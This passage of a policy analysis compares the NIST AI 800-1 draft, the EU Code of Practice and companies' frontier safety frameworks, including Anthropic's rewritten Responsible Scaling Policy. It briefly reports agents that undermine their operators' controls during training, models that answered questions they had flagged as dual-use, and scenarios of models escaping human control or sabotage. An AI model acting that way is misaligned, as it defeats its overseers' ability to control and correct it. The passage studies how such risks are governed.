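The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so generalized accuracy would lie between roughly 63% and 71%. If a company had set a risk tier at 70%, the model's score on the 600 questions would be below the tier, but the company couldn't be confident that its generalized accuracy was too, because the interval includes 70%. The real uncertainty may be larger, because experts picked the questions rather than drawing them at random. AI 800-3 recommends considering more elaborate statistical models (generalized linear mixed models), which can estimate uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

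DualChem also produced a worrying result about safeguards. Models that identified a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases, and whether they answered did not depend on how they rated its risks and benefits. The benchmark provides less evidence about uplift, because a set of questions can't show how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

The last of the three, AI 800-4, covers monitoring after release. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature. NIST (2026) sorts the problems that emerged into categories and records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. It lists what people don't yet know how to do, so it is a step back from the NIST draft, which had already advised developers on monitoring.

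### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They cover agents that, without instruction, undermine their operators' rules or controls. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups the practices into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Developers would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they had contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

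The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is an obvious example of such an incident, although NIST had started work on the subject earlier, with a workshop in May. The NIST draft had left out unintended harm. American guidance now covers some of what the EU code calls loss of control, and it is more direct than the code about what to do when an agent misbehaves during a test.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its standard guidance on responding to computer security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plans came out of the May workshop, in which more than 400 people took part. One part of the update would cover cyber incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST writes the second part, its general guidance will again cover misuse, but only what to do after something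 has gone wrong.

### Did the work stall?

"Stalled" is the right word for AI 800-1. For the center it is wrong, since it has tested dozens of models and published steadily. But its later work covers the draft's seven objectives unevenly:

| Objective in the NIST draft | Later American work |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | No separate guidance announced |
| Plan to manage misuse risk | No separate guidance announced |
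| Protect the model from unauthorized access | Planned security overlays |
| Measure misuse risk | Government tests, DualChem, AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and the new draft on uplift |
| Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Voluntary improvements after government tests |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | AI 800-4, the ten incident practices and plans for SP 800-61 |
| Disclose misuse risk management practices | Reporting steps in the incident practices |

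Work on measurement has fared well because it is technical, it suits a standards agency, and an administration that dislikes regulation can support it without telling companies what to do. The judgements that measurement is supposed to inform have been neglected: how much risk a company should accept, which protections a given capability requires, and when to hold a model back.

Developers can still use the second draft, and finishing it would have had no legal effect because the guidelines are voluntary. But a legislator, an insurer or a large customer would find it easier to cite a finished NIST guideline than a draft the agency seems to have stopped working on. The text is also becoming outdated. It dates from January 2025, before developers had much experience with agents that work for hours on their own, and nobody is revising it in public.

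### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does concern how developers manage themselves. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*.

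In substance, this is closer to the EU code, whose Commitment 8 also calls for board oversight and an auditor, than to the NIST draft, which says little about company roles. The US government has therefore adopted an idea that is also in the EU code, though it has left its own guidelines unfinished.

However, an auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. Under the EU code, the auditor can check a company's actions against the tiers, tests and security goal in its framework. An accord about controls and committees doesn't supply these, so the auditor would have to rely on whatever policy the company had written for itself. NIST's seven objectives would have made a good common checklist.

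### Who signed the EU code

The Commission invited providers to sign the code on 17 July 2025. On 1 August, the day before the duties took effect, it confirmed with the AI Board's agreement that the code was an adequate voluntary tool. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the confirmation covers the general duties in Article 53 and the systemic-risk duties in Article 55.

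Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also listed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. France's Mistral signed as well.

The total number of signatories is a poor measure of the Safety and Security chapter's uptake. The European Commission's list, which it updates as it confirms new signatures, starts with Accexible, a small health-technology company. Such a firm can sign the whole code without owning a model that the chapter covers. The chairs wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, so its uptake depends on whether those providers have signed.

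xAI signed this chapter alone. In a post on its social network X, the company supported the part on safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has the same commitments on dangerous capabilities as OpenAI or Google, and has to find another way to prove that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't mention a chief risk officer, a forecast of the company's next six months or the budget of a hypothetical thief. The drafters could answer that someone has to turn a short legal duty into specific tasks, and that signatories may propose other methods. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker,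 because refusing the code leaves Meta with only the wording of Article 55 and no agreed way to comply with it.

No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The AI Act still applies to them if they place a model on the EU market, which includes publishing weights that people in the EU can download. A Chinese company whose model is in the systemic-risk class must therefore run the same tests and file the same incident reports as Meta. Enforcing this would be harder against a company with no European office, staff or revenue.

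On the day the Commission confirmed the code, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. Meta's refusal shows that a company could say no, but the accusation has some truth, since a company that refuses can expect closer attention from the regulator.

Set side by side, the three voluntary arrangements attracted different companies:

| Company | EU code, August 2025 | Testing agreement with the US center, by May 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
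|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | Not among the six |
| Amazon | Signed | Not named | Not among the six |
| Mistral | Signed | Not named | Not among the six |
| Meta | Refused | Not named | Signed |

Meta accepted an unenforceable accord but refused the EU code, which a regulator would use to judge the company.

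### What a signature changes

Providers that sign the code keep the same legal duties, but signing changes what the regulator looks at. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code. OpenAI, for example, can expect the AI Office to ask whether its Model Report meets Commitment 7. The AI Office would have to ask Meta, which did not sign, more broadly how it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

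Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that has not signed the code has to show how its own measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in an approved code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

A gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that rejected it. Suppose Meta used its own method for deciding whether a cyber risk was acceptable. It could describe the method, compare it with the code's tiers and safety margin, and explain any differences. If its method had no safety margin, the AI Office would see the gap. Meta could argue that the margin is unnecessary, but it would still have to justify departing from the code. It would remain free to use its own method, and that freedom is probably most valuable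 to an open-weight developer, whose releases fit some of the code's measures poorly.

Signing the code can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount. A signatory that made an honest effort and fell short would therefore have a stronger case for leniency than one that ignored its commitments.

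### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce the duties for their first year, until 2 August 2026. It told signatories that if they hadn't yet implemented everything in the code, it would treat them as acting in good faith and help them finish.

The Commission's powers, in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, run from questions to penalties:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. The AI Office may start with a structured dialogue, which is a less formal exchange.
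2. If the information isn't enough, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
3. It can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments of its own during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
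4. It can fine a provider that breaches the Act intentionally or negligently, gives false or misleading information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure.

The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists that can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Office otherwise depends heavily on what companies send it.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

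| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum fine weighs most heavily on small companies, although the Commission must keep each fine proportionate. A large developer might accept a fine of 3% of turnover if releasing a model early were worth more. A recall or restriction could cost the developer far more because it would also stop sales. These powers are therefore likely to deter the richest companies more than fines do, except when a model has open weights and a recall can't remove the copies already downloaded.

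The AI Office will probably rely mostly on information requests for everyday enforcement. It can send one without proof of a breach, and a company that answers falsely risks a fine for the false answer itself. If the company has signed the Code, the AI Office can check the reply against the framework and Model Report it already holds.

The EU code will change too. In its response to the third draft, Hugging Face expected the next review after two years, around July 2027, close to when enforcement begins for older models. By then the AI Office should have a fair number of Model Reports, including the risk tiers that companies chose knowing a regulator would read them.

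## Which approach developers' practice follows

Signatures and citations are weak evidence of whether either text influenced a company, because a company may sign the EU code and only be promising to do what it already does, or may borrow from the NIST draft without mentioning it. Practices that appear in only one of the texts are better evidence, as long as companies had not adopted them before that text was published and no other law explains them.

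By this test, the EU code has had one fairly clear effect on published company frameworks. Companies make heavy use of marginal risk, the central idea of the NIST draft, but an outsider could not distinguish any effect of the draft from older company habits.

### Features that only one text asks for

| Feature | Text that asks for it | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a tested risk | EU code | A lot, if the company has no other reason to test for it |
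| A risk tier that no model has reached | EU code | Little, because companies set such thresholds from 2023 |
| A forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | EU code | A lot, though a company may show it only to the AI Office |
| Risk oversight separate from research and products | EU code | A fair amount, if the separation is explicit |
| A comparison with existing tools | NIST draft | Little, because companies made such comparisons from 2023 |
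| Threat profiles built on proxy models | NIST draft | A lot, because the method is unusual |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | NIST draft, and the EU code in a narrower form | Little |

A developer that protects outside evaluators could be following either NIST or the EU code, since both include such protections. Only a policy that also covered ordinary researchers would suggest that the developer followed NIST, and even then it might have copied the policy from the software industry, where such policies are common.

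Explicit mentions would show more quickly which approach developers follow, but they are rare. Anthropic describes its standards work on its Transparency Hub, where it names NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework but not AI 800-1. This is what one would expect if companies treat the framework as a finished standard and AI 800-1 as an abandoned draft.

### What companies did before either text

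Company frameworks are older than both documents. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, and four more joined them later, but only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral, which made the Seoul promise and later signed the EU code, was not among the twelve. The code doesn't always require publication, so Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office has read, but the public can learn very little about its practice from its signatures alone.

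Developers' early frameworks already contained ideas that later seemed to belong to either NIST's drafts or the EU code. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, called for stronger protections once a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks. This is the concept of marginal risk, though the policy didn't use the term, and it came ten months before NIST's first draft. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, made persuasion one of its four tracked risks, more than a year and a half before the EU code made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk category.

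Anthropic's first policy already included a safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to stop a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between rounds of tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not make the confident predictions the buffer needed. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late and left basic elicitation methods out of some tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

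Anthropic had written the rules itself and wanted to keep them, yet by its own admission its practice differed from its policy within a year. A feature in any company's published framework is therefore stronger evidence of what the company intends than of what its test teams do.

### The main frameworks compared

Harmful manipulation is the easiest of the EU features to look for, because the only check needed is whether a company lists it among the risks it tests for. Most of the versions below date from 2025, when both texts took their present form, and some companies may have changed their lists since.

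| Company | Framework | Main risks it covers | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | No |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Dropped from the tracked risks |
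| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats | No |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, automated AI research | No |
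| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Not as a separate risk |
| Mistral | None on METR's list in December 2025 | – | – |

OpenAI moved away from the EU code's approach to manipulation in spring 2025. The Commission published the code's third draft in March, and it already required developers to address manipulation. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and left it to its rules for model behaviour and use. OpenAI later signed the code, which commits it to define a measurable tier for manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office. Readers therefore can't tell from OpenAI's public April framework whether the company complies with this part of the code.

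Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final EU code appeared. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the new threshold as exploratory. The timing fits well with the explanation that the code prompted the addition, but Google DeepMind had studied persuasion for years and could have added the threshold anyway.

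The February 2025 frameworks came out weeks after NIST's second draft and months before the final EU code. Several of them compare a model with existing tools, as NIST's draft does. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Amazon's threshold for weapons required material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, and OpenAI's April framework tracked only harms that were "net new". NIST and the companies may simply have drawn on the same discussion, since Anthropic had made a similar comparison in 2023 and researchers had argued for assessing marginal risk throughout the debate about open weights.

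### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic gives outsiders the best chance to tell the explanations apart, because it has both a voluntary policy, the RSP, and a separate framework for regulatory compliance. Anthropic says it uses the second, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) "and other regulatory requirements".

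When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, weapons threats, AI sabotage and loss of control as the risks covered. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation, which Anthropic had either added since or left out of the announcement. The framework, which is written for regulators, now covers this risk, but the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy do not.

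California's SB 53 doesn't explain this, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover distorting the beliefs of a large population. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

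Anthropic's own priorities don't explain why its compliance framework covers manipulation either. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers of the most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories of catastrophic risk as biological weapons, large-scale cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic was free to choose these risks, and it left out manipulation. The framework most likely covers manipulation because the EU code requires every signatory to address it.

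This is the clearest sign of the code's influence in any of these frameworks, but it shows only that a signatory put a risk from the EU code on its list. It is not evidence that the tests are good or that a result has ever changed a release.

The other features give a more mixed picture:

| Feature | What Anthropic does | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| A tier that no model has reached | Sets capability thresholds ahead of its models; judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one for AI research | Company habit |
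| A forecast for the next tier | Doesn't list one among the required contents of its Risk Reports | No sign of either text |
| Separate risk oversight | Has a Responsible Scaling Officer, with no rule that keeps the officer out of research or products | Company habit |
| A comparison with existing tools | Uses a fixed baseline for one threshold and competitors' models for some decisions | Company habit, though it fits the NIST draft |
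| Proxy models | Assesses threat models, but doesn't require forecasts from similar deployed models | No sign of the NIST draft |
| Protection for researchers | Has a disclosure policy and pays for flaws in its safety classifiers | Could be either text or neither |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists the team would need to recruit if no AI model were better than the best of 2023. Each new release is compared with that same baseline, so a series of small increases is not hidden by a baseline that rises with each release. NIST's draft permits this comparison but doesn't recommend it.

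The February 2026 judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 also shows how hard it is to meet the EU code's requirement for measurable tiers. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution, consistent with the code's safety margin.

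### The dropped pledge to pause

The sharpest conflict with the EU code comes from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, and to pause if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment, and version 3.4 of July keeps the new approach.

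The policy now has a table that lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans regardless of what its competitors do. The recommendations are what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ on security. For models that could help a well-funded team develop novel weapons, the recommendation is security roughly at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to withstand hacking operations by capable states. For these models, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, applied to more uses of the model.

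Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

People disagreed about what the old promise had meant. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The writer had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a critic replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional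 one was a "massive" change. The critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on others, it could have written that directly.

The critic has the better argument about the text. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is hardest, which is usually when competitors are going ahead. But Anthropic may still be right that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, and a company that no longer believes in a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it later.

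*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports a rather negative first reaction to the policy but points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same, so competition can raise its standards as well as lower them. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

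Neither the NIST draft nor the EU code is likely to have caused the rewrite. If the person leading the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year by February 2026, the effort began around February 2025. That was five months before the final code, which favors the opposite approach. It was also just after NIST's second draft, but Anthropic's argument is about what rivals would do during a pause, which NIST doesn't discuss.

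Other companies had similar clauses earlier. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It presented its security and deployment measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

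Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe can have the same effect, even though it doesn't refer to rivals. If two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same month, the first to release might find that its model uniquely enables an attack. After that release, the second could argue that its own model no longer does.

### Whether competitor clauses fit Measure 4.2

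Under Measure 4.2 of the code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory proceeds only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Anthropic's argument concerns the combined risk from all developers. A model could pose an unacceptable risk even if its release left the combined risk no higher than it would otherwise have been.

Some uses of a competitor clause fit the EU code. Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that explains how to attack a certain kind of industrial controller, and a signatory's model gives the same explanation. The signatory's model would stay in the same risk tier, but the signatory might justify lighter protections for that tier and record the reason in its changelog.

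Other uses don't fit the Code. Suppose the signatory concludes that its model poses an unacceptable risk of escaping human control, but that pausing would let a careless competitor take the lead. Measure 4.2 has no exception for this argument, though it may be a serious moral reason to go ahead. The signatory would have to reduce the risk, restrict the model or hold it back. It couldn't point to the competitor's equally risky model, because the accident risks from the two models add up.

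Anthropic's clause could cover either kind of case. It applies when Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. Its Risk Report then has to address four more subjects:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors;
- how much this comparison influenced the assessment;
- the benefits of continuing;
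- what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees who help choose the board. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

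These safeguards are better than those the NIST draft suggests for marginal risk. NIST recommends the comparison but doesn't ask for higher approval when a release depends on it. But compared with the EU code, they are mostly rules about who decides and what Anthropic must disclose. Anthropic could follow them, candidly explain its decision, and still release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's policy also requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A signatory's case to the AI Office would be weak if it depended on the benefits.

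Anthropic could answer that the RSP is not its compliance document. It calls the RSP voluntary and uses other documents to cover any legal requirements that go further. That answers the charge that the RSP's new text itself breaches the code. But the company makes only one decision about each release. If the RSP allowed a release and Measure 4.2 did not, Anthropic would have to follow the code or stop claiming to adhere to it.

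Anthropic would find it hard to avoid such a conflict by keeping the model out of Europe. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as sale. Anthropic might argue that the measure doesn't apply to a model it never sells in the EU, because the AI Act's duties depend on a model's reaching the EU market, but it would still give up European revenue while its competitors went on selling there. The clause therefore matters most in the situation Anthropic wrote it for, and it has not yet been tested in that situation.

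### Studies that score the frameworks

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) collected passages from the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies that matched the sixteen safety and security commitments in the code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They warned that this was not an assessment of legal compliance.

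The companies had published these documents before the code was final, so the final text can't have caused the similarity, and the study isn't evidence that companies follow the code. More plausibly, the drafters wrote down much of what leading companies already claimed to do. Anthropic's announcement that it intended to sign fits this explanation, since it described the code as advancing principles the company had long championed.

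A passage can also match a measure without committing the company to everything the measure requires. A company that writes "we may consult external experts" has said something relevant to the measure on outside evaluators, but hasn't promised them 20 business days or a version of the model without safeguards.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, applied a stricter standard. In its ratings of July 2025, the month the code appeared, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The criteria came from general risk management, not the code, so the scores don't measure compliance with it. They are still a useful baseline because the final code had not had time to affect them.

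*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains how assessors calculate such a score. They mark each criterion from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 points near the ends of the scale and 25 points in the middle. A framework that never mentions a subject gets 0%, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%, and one that covers it moderately well gets 50%. The assessors then average the marks, weighting each criterion by importance.

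An average can hide a failure that would matter under the EU code. Suppose a framework scores 90% on nine equally weighted criteria and 0% on the tenth, which is a safety margin. Its total would be a high 81%, but the signatory would lack something that Measure 4.1 requires for every risk. Conversely, a company with careful test teams would score badly if its framework were short and vague.

The study notes that its criteria resemble some of the code's provisions and suggests that later work could align the two or map one to the other to help assess compliance. Scoring the 2026 frameworks with the July 2025 criteria would be just as useful. If signatories had improved much more than Meta, which refused to sign, that would be evidence that the code influenced them. If all had improved equally, a common cause such as California's law would be more likely.

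The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares company practice with individual measures of the code, including the four compulsory risks, the writing of risk scenarios and open-ended testing. Comparing measure by measure avoids the problem with averages. The institute's companion table on risk analysis records that OpenAI defines two mostly qualitative thresholds for each risk, "High" and "Critical". "High" requires stronger security and safeguards, and "Critical" can halt development. But the institute found no clear mapping from most of these thresholds to specific tests or numbers. The EU code requires tiers to be measurable, so a signatory with thresholds like these would need to give the AI Office more detail than the public framework contains.

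### California's law and other explanations

California's SB 53 is the strongest alternative explanation for what changed after July 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU code, it is binding and requires publication. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The same document may also help Anthropic meet the EU code, but the California law determined its timing.

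California law may explain why Anthropic keeps two frameworks. The state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a company has a reason to put only firm commitments in that document and keep its more ambitious or changeable goals elsewhere. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, which would be awkward if a state could enforce the text. Anthropic describes the targets in its separate safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

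METR's example for companies illustrates how much of a framework could come from either law. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU code. By November, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also drew on SB 53 and included a key showing which passages came from the code or the AI Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither. The additions included a section on reporting risks from a company's internal use of its models.

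METR's example also includes a specific, measurable tier for cyber offence, which covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would secure its weights against most malicious attackers, and before selling access, it would check the identity of customers who wanted the advanced hacking abilities. METR doesn't believe that the framework as a whole reduces risks to an acceptable level, and wouldn't recommend it if regulations didn't require a framework. A company could therefore adopt every section and still fall short of the EU code's standard.

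A feature that METR traces only to the EU code in its key, such as forecasts for higher tiers, would be evidence of European influence if it appeared in a company's framework. A general section on cybersecurity or incident response would be much weaker evidence, because both laws cover those subjects.

SB 53, a binding law, could also have given NIST's AI 800-1 more influence if NIST had finished it. METR quotes a provision requiring a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A finished AI 800-1 would have been an obvious candidate, and companies would have had to decide whether to cite it. They can ignore an unfinished draft much more easily. This loss of influence may be the largest practical consequence of the delay.

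New York's RAISE Act is a weaker explanation for the changes so far. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so although companies may have begun preparing, it is unlikely to have shaped Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. The Act will make later changes harder to attribute, since a developer may then revise one framework to meet EU, California and New York requirements at once.

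Companies' existing practices explain more of the common content than any of these laws. Capability thresholds, tests before release and stronger protections for more capable models all appeared in 2023. Even the present RSP has an older core of an internal officer responsible for the policy, thresholds that trigger protections, and regular reports. The EU code seems to have changed the coverage of more peripheral risks.

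The regulation Anthropic hopes for is closer to the European approach than its own pledges are. Anthropic writes that third parties should decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those developers' arguments are adequate. The AI Office does much of this for the Code's signatories, while NIST's draft leaves both decisions to the developer.

### What outsiders cannot see

The most informative evidence is in the AI Office's files, because signatories send it their full frameworks and Model Reports, while the public may get summaries or nothing. A forecast of when a company will pass its next tier belongs in the framework, so a company that hasn't published one may still have followed the code and written a careful forecast.

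System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, fill only part of the gap. They can show that a company tested for manipulation, but not whether it allowed the margin it promised or overruled a risk officer before the release. Anthropic's Risk Reports also explain its reasons for proceeding, and the company promises to share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees. It must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In other cases, outside review is mostly a goal, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

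At least once a year after releasing a model, each signatory must also assess whether it has followed its own framework, record any failures and their causes, and plan how to prevent more. Anthropic separately commissions an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether those procedures made the models safe.

If the AI Office published anonymous totals, outsiders could learn much more without seeing anything dangerous. It could report how many signatories have a measurable tier for manipulation, how many forecasts gave dates that proved too late, or how often a company delayed a release because it found a risk unacceptable. The number of delays would be the best evidence of whether Measure 4.2 affects decisions, because if there were none, companies may only be doing what they would have done without the rule.

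The AI Office needs enough experts to produce such figures and to notice when a well-written report rests on a poor test. The Future of Life Institute published the chairs and vice-chairs' statement on the final code, in which they urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.
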